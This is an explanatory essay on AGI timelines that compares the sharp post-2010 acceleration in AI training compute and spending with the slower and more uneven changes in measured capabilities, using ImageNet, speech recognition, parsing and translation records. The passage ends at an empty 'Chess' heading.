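# When AI inputs break from trend and capabilities do not: what the mismatch says about AGI timelines

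## What does it mean for AI inputs to break from trend while capabilities do not?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. This definition, from Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, includes a set of narrower programs that can do this together. AGI has been a central aim of AI research since the field began, by most accounts at Dartmouth in 1956. People who forecast its arrival can look at the history of inputs, which are what developers put into their systems, and of capabilities, which are what those systems can do. Around 2010, the trend in inputs turned sharply upward, while the trend in capabilities changed much less. People have drawn opposite conclusions from the surge in inputs.

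### What the two records measure

An input indicator measures what goes into AI development. The main one here is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it does its task well. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a single addition or multiplication is one example of such an operation. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a chip's speed.

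Developers often leave training compute out of their papers, so researchers estimate it. Epoch AI's article *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) describes two methods. One counts the operations from the model's design and the details of its training. The other starts from the hardware and the hours it ran, then guesses how much of its top speed the run used, often 10%. In the paper of the same name behind that article, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) expect most of their estimates to be right within a factor of about two. An error of that size matters little in a record that spans about nineteen orders of magnitude. The estimates cover only the final training run, because papers rarely report the trial runs and failures that came before it.

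Training cost, the other input indicator, is the price of that compute. It grows more slowly than compute because a dollar buys more operations every year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, reports that training costs grow 3.5 times a year and the compute used to train leading language models grows 5 times a year.

A capability indicator measures what AI systems can do. Examples are the share of images a program labels wrongly, a chess rating, and a score that combines many tests. METR, which evaluates AI models, publishes an indicator called the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) into a single scale.

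A point on a capability index depends on the choice of tests and of curve, whereas a FLOP is the same thing in 1960 and in 2026. For a mathematics index in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers gave each model an ability θ, and each question a difficulty b and a steepness a. They took the model's chance of answering correctly to be σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and chose the values of θ, a and b that best fit the actual right and wrong answers. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of getting it right. The fit doesn't determine the size of a point, so the researchers set it by convention, placing Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

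### Jumps and changes of slope

Training compute has grown so much that on an ordinary chart, all but the latest few systems appear flat along the bottom. Researchers therefore plot it on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude (OOM). A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year forms a straight line on this scale, and the line's slope is its growth rate. For example, growth of 5 times a year is 0.7 OOMs a year, since log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.7, which means a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's time horizon for the same reason. The ECI doesn't need a logarithm, and its growth is measured in points per year.

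A structural break is a date at which the level or growth rate of a series changes by more than noise explains. Statisticians call the stretch between two breaks a "regime", so a series with m breaks has m + 1 regimes, each with its own coefficients. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) describes the standard way to find unknown break dates, which is to compare the possible dates and keep those that give the smallest sum of squared errors around the fitted lines.

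Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, modelled the 1929 crash as a sudden change in the level of American economic series, and the slowdown after the 1973 oil shock as a change in the slope of national output. Suppose a compute series stands at 10¹² FLOP in 2010 and has been growing by 0.2 OOMs a year. With a break in level, it jumps a hundredfold just after 2010 and then grows at the old rate. With a break in slope, it doesn't jump, but its growth rises to 0.6 OOMs a year.

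| Year | No break | Break in level | Break in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ |
| 2010 | 10¹² | 10¹² | 10¹² |
| 2015 | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| 2020 | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁸ |

The two series that break from trend have the same value in 2015, so an observer with only that year's figure could not tell a one-off gain from a lasting change in growth rate. By 2020 the two series differ by a factor of 100.

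Analysts can separate the two effects with a regression of the form y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX. Here y is the logarithm of compute, T is the number of years since the break, and X is 0 before the break and 1 after it. The coefficient β₂ is the jump, and β₃ is the change in slope. In the table, β₀ is 12 and β₁ is 0.2 throughout; the break in level has β₂ = 2 and β₃ = 0, and the break in slope has β₂ = 0 and β₃ = 0.4. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a paper on learning losses from school closures, gives two measurements on each side of the break as the minimum for such a fit. With only two, the line on each side passes exactly through both points, which leaves no way to judge the noise.

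### Forecasting from the outside

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, recalls a team in 1970s Israel that was writing a school curriculum and textbook on decision making. About a year in, the members privately guessed how long a finished draft would take, and their guesses clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. The team took another eight years to finish the book.

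The members had taken the inside view, reasoning from the details of their own project. A forecaster taking the outside view starts with the base rate in a reference class, meaning a set of similar cases, and then adjusts for the particular case. Kahneman admits that the close match in this story was a fluke. He claims only that a well-chosen class puts a forecaster in the right region.

Davidson applies the idea to AGI with a thought experiment. Someone goes into isolation in 1956 and gets a yearly update on the inputs to AI research, such as researcher-years and compute, along with the fact that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI by some later date, and treats the answer as a prior, a probability that further evidence can change. The person never learns how good the systems have become, so the setup helps show how much we can infer from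 inputs alone, but it leaves out evidence from capabilities.

To update a prior, a forecaster needs a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Evidence therefore supports a hypothesis "by undermining its competitors", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* puts it.

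Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI has entered a new regime, which is odds of 1 to 4. Growth in compute then triples. If she considers a tripling 60% likely in a new regime and 30% likely otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 2, the odds become 2 to 4, and her probability rises to a third. If she considers it 60% likely either way, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 20%. Most of the difficulty is in estimating how likely a tripling would be without a new regime. The 30% is an average over every rival explanation, weighted by how plausible each was to begin with, including the possibility that developers spend more because each improvement has become more expensive.

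The forecaster must still work out what a new regime would imply for AGI timelines. Suppose she gives AGI within fifteen years a 30% chance in a new regime and a 5% chance otherwise. Raising her probability of a new regime from 20% to a third then raises her overall probability of AGI from 10% to about 13%. (All these numbers are invented.) If she also has the capability record, she has to estimate the probability of seeing both a sharp break in inputs and a faint one in capabilities under each hypothesis.

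### What a new regime could be

In statistics, a new regime is just a stretch of data with new coefficients. Forecasters usually mean more than that by the phrase, which has at least three possible meanings.

- **Faster inputs.** Developers put in more compute and money each year than the old trend implied, whatever they get for it.
- **Better returns on inputs.** The same compute buys more capability than before. Algorithmic progress has this effect: as Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes it, better algorithms, data and training techniques let models reach the same capabilities with less computation.
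- **A method that can reach AGI where earlier ones could not.** If older approaches would have stalled short of AGI at any scale, their failures reveal little about the prospects of a method that would not stall.

Input indicators are direct evidence only that inputs are growing faster. A compute chart can show that developers are using more compute, but it would look the same whether the extra compute improved capabilities a lot or very little. A forecaster needs evidence about capabilities, or an argument about the methods themselves, to conclude that returns on inputs have improved or that a method can reach AGI.

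Sevilla and colleagues found that the training compute of milestone AI systems grew by about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year before 2010 and about 0.6 afterwards, with no noticeable jump at the break. The best-known capability result of the next few years was that of AlexNet, a neural network entered in the 2012 round of ImageNet, an annual image-labelling contest. It mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while no team in the two previous years had got below 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that this improvement was worth between three and six years of progress at the earlier rate. But a large gain on one test does not show that the pace of progress had tripled for good, and the clearer speed-up in general measures of capability came only in 2024, with models trained to reason at length before answering. This leaves open whether the break in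 inputs should have raised anyone's probability of AGI when it appeared, or whether it mostly reflected a rise in spending that cannot continue forever.

There are three readings to test, and more than one may be partly right.

**A new regime with delayed results**

Something changed around 2010, but capability measures reflected the change only after years of accumulated compute and further work on methods. Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, used the same kind of data, a steep trend in the compute used by the largest projects, to argue that "near-term AGI" was plausible.

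In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a guest post for AI Impacts, Garfinkel reports Brockman's argument and explains how the same trend could support the opposite conclusion. If observers had been underestimating the growth of compute, they had also been overestimating what each unit of it achieved. Capabilities can stay on trend while inputs grow by three times as many orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, if each OOM yields a third of the gain. For example, adding 0.2 OOMs a year at 30 points per OOM and adding 0.6 OOMs a year at 10 points per OOM both produce 6 points of progress a year.

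The mismatch may come from poor measurement in at least one of the two records. AI Impacts' estimate for AlexNet was three years using the raw error rate, four using its logarithm, and six using its reciprocal, and it had only two earlier contests from which to estimate a trend. The compute data are also sparse in places. Sevilla and colleagues based their pre-2010 growth rate on 19 systems spread over almost six decades.

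## How sharp was the change in training compute around 2010, and what caused it?

The main evidence for a break is a dataset of 123 milestone systems, dating back to 1952, that Sevilla and colleagues published in 2022. Each system had to learn from data, advance the state of the art, and be notable in some further way, such as having more than a thousand citations. The researchers dropped a few systems that used very little compute for their time, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute in each period.

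From 1952 to 2010, compute doubled every 21.3 months (95% interval 17.0 to 29.3), based on 19 systems. This is roughly the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2010 to 2022, compute doubled every 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0), based on 72 systems. This second figure leaves out a small group of unusually large models that began with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in late 2015. (The 72 systems actually match a fit that starts in 2012. The fit from 2010 has 77 systems and a doubling time of 5.6 months.)

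Yearly growth in training compute rose from about 1.48 times to about 4.3 times. Over twelve years, the old rate multiplies compute roughly 100-fold and the new one 40-million-fold. Individual systems show a similar increase to the new rate. On Epoch AI's list of models since 2010, the largest from 2010 is a language model from Johns Hopkins University, which used 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Google's PaLM, from April 2022, used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 46 million times as much.

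The uncertainty in the two growth rates is too small to explain the difference between them. If compute doubled only every 9 months after 2010, the slow end of the interval, it would still have grown 65,000-fold in twelve years. At the fast end of the interval for the earlier period, it would have grown about 350-fold in the same time.

### A change of slope with no visible jump

The two lines that Sevilla and colleagues fitted almost meet. The 1952–2009 line ends at about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and the line for ordinary-sized models from 2010 starts at about 4 × 10¹⁴. In the previous section's regression, the jump β₂ is therefore close to zero, while the change in slope β₃ is about 0.46 OOMs a year (0.63 minus 0.17).

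A one-off rise of two or three times could still have occurred without being visible in such scattered data. In 2011 alone, the systems on Epoch AI's list range from about 10¹⁵ to 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a factor of around 50.

The scatter also makes the break hard to date. Many histories start the deep learning era with AlexNet in 2012. Moving the break to that year barely changes the growth rates, with doubling times of 19.6 months before the break and 5.7 months after it. It also leaves a roughly thirteen-fold gap between the end of the earlier trend line and the start of the later one, so 2010 fits a pure change of slope slightly better. But that gap is smaller than the spread within a single year, so I would not put much weight on it.

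Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 mainly for historical reasons. Researchers already had neural networks as large as AlexNet in the early 2000s, and by 2010 some networks had nine hidden layers, compared with AlexNet's eight. Researchers had also trained networks on graphics processing units (GPUs) since the mid-2000s. These chips were designed to draw images, but they suit neural networks because they do many simple operations in parallel. In speech recognition, deep learning became the dominant approach between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet won its contest.

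### Earlier estimates and the very large models

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the analysis that Garfinkel's post reinterprets, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found a much faster rate. Across 15 systems released since 2012, compute doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than elevenfold a year. In a 2019 addendum, Girish Sastry and colleagues added older systems and found that compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, though they tried only to get the order of magnitude right for those systems. They also noticed that the booms and busts in AI funding barely show up in the compute data, although the data leave out expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules), which attracted much of the early money.

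Both analyses therefore find a slow era close to Moore's law, followed by a fast one. They disagree about the fast era largely because they cover different years. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the period from AlexNet to the end of 2017, the doubling time fell to 3.7 months. Several enormous game-playing systems appeared just before that period ended. Starting from those systems instead makes growth look slow. Alex Lyzhov did this in 2021 and found that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017.

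Sevilla and colleagues handle this by fitting a separate trend to the largest models, which starts two to three orders of magnitude above the trend for the rest and doubles every 9.9 months. They based it on 16 systems, which they picked by eye before setting a threshold that matched their selection, and they accept that other interpretations are possible. The training compute of the game-playing systems is also uncertain. Epoch AI lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 300 times less than Lyzhov's comparison implies. Most of that system's compute was used to simulate games for training data, so the lower figure may leave out the simulations.

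### How well the break holds up

With so few early systems, one or two odd cases could distort the old growth rate. One check is to look only at systems that set a new record for compute. In the data of Sevilla and colleagues, records doubled every 19.9 months before 2009 and every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016. These fits use only ten and seven systems, so the intervals are wide (14.4 to 30.4 months and 3.1 to 11.9 months), but they don't overlap. Growth after the break was also fast in more than one field. Compute doubled every 6.0 months in vision and every 4.8 months in language, and only games had no consistent trend.

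The choice of "notable" systems is harder to check. The researchers used their own judgement to select systems from 2020 onwards, because citations had not yet built up. They expect that a larger sample would contain more small experiments, especially recent ones, because old and little-cited papers are harder to find. They reason that this would make the early doubling time slightly longer and the recent one shorter, so the break would look sharper. Nobody has yet added these papers to the dataset, but the argument suggests that selection did not create the break.

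In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 compute estimates for models released since 2010, up from 98. It found that training compute grew 4.1 times a year (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6), close to the earlier result. The researchers then compared four shapes for the trend on a logarithmic scale, scoring each with the Bayesian information criterion. The score falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra parameter, so lower is better. Scores are comparable only within a column. "Frontier" models are those among the ten largest by compute when they came out.

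| Shape of the trend, 2010 to May 2024 | Notable models | Frontier models | Frontier without AlphaGo Master and Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1351.9 | 239.3 | 222.4 |
| Line with a kink | 1358.1 | 201.4 | 201.5 |
| Two lines with a jump between them | 1361.3 | 195.1 | 203.2 |
| Hyperbola (ever-faster growth) | 1354.5 | 276.1 | 261.6 |

A straight line scores best for notable models, but only narrowly. When the researchers resampled the data, a kinked line scored better 42% of the time, so they could not rule out a change in the growth rate. A straight line fits frontier models badly because their growth slowed to about 4.2 times a year around 2018, though the slowdown could date from anywhere between late 2016 and mid-2019. If the two AlphaGo systems are included, the growth rate after the slowdown is lower, at 3.3 times a year.

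Because these fits start in 2010, they can't test the break itself, but they are evidence against one alternative. Epoch AI raises the possibility that growth has accelerated smoothly over the whole history of the field, with no distinct break in 2010. In that case growth should have kept accelerating, but at the frontier it slowed, and the hyperbola, which represents accelerating growth, has the worst score in both frontier columns. A fairly abrupt change around 2010, followed by a milder slowdown, fits the record better.

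Growth has stayed far above the old rate since then. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year on average since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. It also estimates that the five largest models now use about 10,000 times as much compute as the five largest did in 2020.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

The compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the top speed of each chip, the length of the run, and the share of that top speed the run achieves. OpenAI calculated this for AlexNet and for Xception, a 2016 image classifier, assuming in both cases that the chips ran at a third of their top speed.

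| | AlexNet (2012) | Xception (2016) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2 | 60 | 30 |
| Top speed per chip (trillion FLOP per second) | 1.58 | 8.5 | 5.4 |
| Training time (days) | 5.5 | 30 | 5.5 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 4.4 × 10²⁰ | 880 |

On a logarithmic scale, half of the increase came from using more chips, and the other half was split about evenly between faster chips and a longer training run. Two systems can't establish a trend, but Epoch AI found a similar pattern in frontier models since 2018. Each year, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69, training time by 1.53 and chip speed by 1.41. On the same scale, more chips account for about 40% of that growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for just over a quarter. The three rates multiply to 3.6, somewhat below the annual growth factor of 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, because its data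 is incomplete for some models.

Those proportions barely change when the researchers use the top 5 or top 15 models instead of the top 10, although the number of chips matters slightly more in the top 5. Better use of each chip seems to have added little. Among the 22 models with an estimate, the share of the chips' top speed achieved in training grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year.

### What a dollar buys

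Using more chips or running them for longer costs more money, but using faster chips might not if they also provide more computation per dollar. How much of the break came from higher spending therefore depends on whether the price of computation began to fall faster.

Hardware price-performance improved no faster after the break around 2010 than before it, and if anything more slowly. Epoch AI compiled prices and speeds for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The speed that a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72), or rose by a factor of about 1.32 a year. For the GPUs that machine learning researchers used, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but the difference was not statistically significant, and part of it may come from laboratories choosing better chips over time. Earlier studies of computer processors, covering much of the twentieth century, had put the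 doubling time between 1.6 and 2.3 years.

The figures below are all in orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, so growth in spending equals growth in compute minus growth in compute per dollar.

| | Before 2010 | After 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Compute per dollar | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Remainder: spending per training run | −0.02 to 0.04 | 0.51 |

On these figures, researchers before 2010 spent about the same on each training run from one decade to the next, but the money bought more computation. After 2010, spending per run more than tripled every year. Cheaper hardware alone could explain the new trend only if the computation a dollar buys had doubled every six months.

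Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) gives much the same rate, 0.49 OOMs a year between 2009 and 2022 (90% interval 0.37 to 0.56). Much of this agreement is to be expected, since the report's main method combines the same two trends. A second method, which uses the prices of the GPUs used to train 48 systems, gives 0.44. On the main trend line, the hardware cost of a training run rises from two cents in mid-2009 to $80,000 in mid-2022. Any one of these costs could be several times too high or too low, because the calculation assumes that every developer replaced its hardware after two years and used 35% of its top speed.

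The GPU price trend does leave out two sources of cheaper computation, the move from ordinary processors to GPUs and the use of less precise numbers. OpenAI describes GPUs as uncommon in machine learning before 2012. The trend measures speed with 32-bit numbers, and Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that switching to 16-bit numbers on specialised circuits made chips about ten times faster. Those formats appeared only from 2016, too late to have started the break. Compute was also growing by an extra 0.46 OOMs a year, so a tenfold gain covers just over two years of the difference. If the move to GPUs was worth another factor of ten (a figure chosen only for illustration), the two together would explain a little over four of the twelve years to 2022.

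Better cost data exist for recent years. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of each training run by adding the value the hardware lost during the run to the cost of electricity (*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*). Across 41 frontier models, this cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). By this measure, training GPT-4 cost about $40 million, although buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. Estimates based on rental prices for the same chips were about twice as high but grew at a similar rate, by a factor of 2.5 a year.

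Spending grew 2.4 times a year, while frontier compute has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. These rates suggest that spending accounted for around 60% of the growth in compute, measured in orders of magnitude, and cheaper computation for the rest. This split is rough because the two samples cover somewhat different models and years. At Epoch AI's current rates, 3.5 times a year for cost and 5 for compute, spending's share is nearly 80%.

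Chip prices support that last estimate. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023 (90% interval 1.36 to 1.66), and 3.5 times 1.49 is 5.2. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did at its 2016 launch, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

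### Why developers began to use more

Before developers could spend more on a single training run, they needed ways to use many chips at once. OpenAI describes this happening in stages. From 2012 to 2014, most of the results it examined used one to eight GPUs, because few groups had the software and equipment for more. From 2014 to 2016, the large projects used 10 to 100, but splitting the training data among more chips brought diminishing returns. New training methods and faster connections between chips then increased the number of chips a run could use effectively.

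Another part of the explanation is that researchers had been using very little of the computation they could afford, which Epoch AI calls a "compute overhang". On its account, developers realised that deep learning gave good results at larger scale and moved quickly to small but growing clusters of GPUs. Beyond roughly 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, so growth slowed. Epoch AI considers this a plausible explanation for the slowdown around 2018 but is not confident in it.

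The sizes of the early systems are consistent with this explanation. One graphics card of the kind used for AlexNet, running at a third of its top speed, could have trained the 2010 Johns Hopkins model in about 29 hours. The 10²² FLOP threshold is nearly 200,000 times that model's training compute. Language models later followed a similar pattern. Their training compute grew 9.5 times a year from mid-2017, when the now-standard transformer design appeared. Growth among the largest ones slowed to about 5 times a year around mid-2020, once they had caught up with the biggest systems in other fields.

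Sevilla and colleagues suggest other possible reasons for a slowdown: the chip shortage of 2020–22, the engineering difficulty of spreading one model over many machines, limited budgets, and large models that companies kept secret. The shortage came too late to explain a change in 2018. The engineering and budget limits are close to what we would expect under the overhang account, since developers would meet them only after using up the easily available computing power.

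An overhang can explain a burst of fast growth, but frontier growth after 2018 was still far above the pre-2010 rate of 1.48 times a year. By then developers were paying for much larger clusters, and the type of developer had changed. The first thirteen systems on Epoch AI's list, up to June 2012, all came from universities and research institutes, which could run experiments costing a few dollars on equipment they already had. A run like GPT-4's needed a company with access to hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips.

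## Did AI capabilities also change course around 2010?

No general record of capabilities matches the one for training compute. Today's general scales, such as the ECI and the time horizon, mostly describe systems built long after 2010, so anyone looking for a change around 2010 has to go through older records one domain at a time. Most of these records end between 2010 and 2019, and many of their tests stopped being hard for AI years ago.

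### Image classification

The ImageNet contest began in 2010. Each year, teams trained programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories and tested them on new photographs. Each photograph had a single official label, even if it showed both a strawberry and an apple, so the organisers let a program give five answers and counted it right if any matched. A program's top-5 error is the share of photographs on which all five answers were wrong. The results up to 2014 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), and the last two come from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

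| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the previous error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | XRCE (Xerox) | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 0.7 a year | 21% a year |

The winners of 2010 and 2011 relied on image features designed by hand. AlexNet, the 2012 winner, had 60 million adjustable numbers and learned from raw pixels. The runner-up that year still used the older methods and mislabelled 26.2% of the photographs, slightly more than the 2011 winner. By 2013 the vast majority of entries used networks of AlexNet's type.

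Some sources give AlexNet's error as 15.3% instead of 16.4%. Both figures are correct. The team got 16.4% using only the contest's training images, and 15.3% with entries also trained on a larger ImageNet release from autumn 2011. The lower figure became well known because the team quoted it in its paper, but 16.4% is the fairer comparison with rivals who used only the contest's images.

The organisers also changed some of the categories between 2010 and 2012, which might have made the task easier. A comparison on the 2010 test images suggests that this did not cause the jump. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the AlexNet team's paper, reports that the best hand-designed methods got 28.2% and later 25.7% of those images wrong, while the team's network got 17.0% wrong.

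### How large was the jump?

AI Impacts' estimate that AlexNet was worth three, four or six years of progress uses a measure that the group applies to many technologies and describes in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The group takes the average yearly progress before the new result, works out how many years the new gain would have taken at that rate, and subtracts the years that actually passed.

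| Unit | Gain, 2010–11 | Gain, 2011–12 | Years of earlier progress | Minus the one year that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm (base 2) of the error | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| 1 divided by the error | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

With the 15.3% figure, the results would be about three, five and seven years. AI Impacts considers the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error more sensible measures than the raw error, because cutting the error from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. AlexNet does not reach ten years, the group's threshold for a substantial jump, on any of the three measures. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts' wider search, found ten events that were clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress on some measure.

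However, the estimate depends on a single year of earlier progress. AlexNet would have been worth 6.4 years on the raw error if the 2011 winner had done one percentage point worse, and 1.5 years if it had done one point better. AI Impacts also calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous", since a straight line, an exponential and a reciprocal curve can all pass through the results for 2010 and 2011.

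The 2012 runner-up is a third data point for the older methods, and it makes AlexNet look more unusual. The best hand-designed system improved by only 2 points from 2010 to 2012, or 1 point a year. At that pace, AlexNet's 9.8-point lead over the runner-up equals almost ten years of progress. This figure is also rough, but it shows how much the estimate depends on which results are used to measure the earlier pace.

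AI Impacts designed its measure to find sudden jumps, so a lasting change of pace needs a separate check. In the year before AlexNet, the lowest ImageNet error rate fell by 9%. From 2012 to 2015, it fell by an average of 40% a year. Measured in percentage points, progress also sped up, from 2.4 points a year to 4.3, before slowing as the error rate approached zero. Progress on ImageNet therefore both jumped and sped up in 2012, although the evidence for the earlier pace is thin. Greater effort may explain some of the faster progress. The contest had 21 teams in its first three years combined, 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014.

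A comparison with people also points to a break. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) puts the error rate of an untrained person at about 19%, the median of five people who tried the task, and that of a trained person at 5.1%. By the group's count, image classifiers took more than fourteen years to reach the untrained level and only three more to pass the trained one. The start of the first period is uncertain because the group did not know when the first successful classifiers appeared.

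### Other vision tasks

Older vision contests help fill in the years before ImageNet. Grace's 2013 survey, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, draws on PASCAL VOC, a series of image contests whose organisers sometimes ran new programs on earlier years' images so that results were comparable. Progress in detection, which requires a program to locate objects in an image, was slow in 2011, and accuracy fell for some types of object. Face recognition, by contrast, improved in successive government evaluations before the field adopted deep learning. US defence spending on biometrics rose from $377 million in 2007 to $770 million in 2011, so this field had its own surge in inputs.

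Object detection changed later than classification. ImageNet added a detection contest in 2013, and the winning team still relied mainly on hand-designed features, using a neural network to help rank the results. The team scored 22.6 out of 100 on the contest's measure of precision. In 2014 the best score was 43.9 with extra training images and 37.2 without them. Russakovsky and colleagues call 2012 a "turning point" for large-scale object recognition, though they give no single date for vision as a whole. The detection scores suggest that some tasks followed about two years later.

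### Speech recognition

Speech recognition benchmarks go back much further than ImageNet. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested systems on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers. The standard measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken.

Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015) reviewed twenty years of results in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*. A strong system of 1995 had an error rate of 43%, and a Cambridge University system reached 19.3% in 2000. In 2004, IBM won a different telephone-speech evaluation with 15.2%. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, reported 84% accuracy on the Switchboard test in 2011, an error rate of 16%. IBM had reached 8.0% by 2015 and 5.5% by 2017 (the 2017 figure is from Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017, *English Conversational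 Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*).

| Period | Word error rate | Fall in points per year | Percentage fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 43% to 19.3% | 4.7 | 15% |
| 2000–2011 | 19.3% to 16% | 0.3 | 2% |
| 2011–2017 | 16% to 5.5% | 1.8 | 16% |

Speech recognition improved about eight times faster after 2011 than in the decade before, in percentage terms. That was about the same pace as in the late 1990s, and it was slower in percentage points. Whether speech recognition broke from trend therefore depends on how far back the trend goes. Data starting in 2000 would show a sharp break, but the full record could be read as a long stall followed by a return to the old pace.

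The early figures come from different tests and teams, so the exact rates are uncertain. The stall may also be partly due to reduced effort. According to *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), telephone speech had been an evaluation task for government-sponsored research about a decade earlier, before deep learning took over. If researchers worked on the task less in the years between, progress would have slowed whatever methods they used.

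Still, deep learning helped to end the stall. IBM's 2004 result came at the height of the older statistical method, which modelled sounds with mixtures of bell curves. Saon, Kuo and colleagues report that deep networks let several laboratories "easily" reach error rates of 12 to 14% with much simpler systems. Hannun's *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (2021) also credits deep learning for the "remarkable" fall in error rates between 2010 and 2020, and lists faster GPUs and better learning algorithms among the main causes. Other improvements also helped. In IBM's 2015 system, better models of which words tend to follow one another cut the error rate from 9.3% to 8.0%, and only part of that gain came from neural networks.

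Specialists' expectations at the time are further evidence that something had changed. Grace cites a 2012 talk by the speech researcher Roger K. Moore, who thought that error rates for conversational speech were levelling off at 20 to 50%. In 2015 Saon, Kuo and colleagues expected machines to match human accuracy within a decade, though they thought this would probably take several orders of magnitude more training data. Seventeen months later, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) reported an error rate of 5.8% for Microsoft's system, against 5.9% for professional transcribers. The human figure is disputed, however. IBM had used an older estimate of around 4%, and a later experiment gave 5.1%, so the 5.5% machine error rate of 2017 was still higher than both.

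### Parsing and translation

The records for text are poorer and give at best a faint sign of faster progress. For parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure, Grace lists accuracies of 60 to 77% in 1989, 90% in 1992, 92.0% in 2005 and 93.2% in 2008. Tech Monitor gives 93% in 2012 for sentences of fewer than 40 words and almost 95% in 2017 for sentences of any length. Most of the recorded improvement happened around 1990. On these numbers, errors fell by about 2% a year between 1992 and 2008 and by 6 or 7% a year between 2012 and 2017. The true speed-up may have been larger, since long sentences are harder to parse, but Grace passes on a warning that even the accuracies from 2005 to 2008 are not directly comparable.

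For machine translation, Grace found a usable comparison only between 2008 and 2009. Most teams that entered a US government evaluation in both years improved their scores. She also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose colleague told him that a gain of two points on the standard 100-point scale was "really hard". This suggests slow progress before deep learning, but the data end in 2009, so they can't show whether progress changed around 2010.

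### Chess

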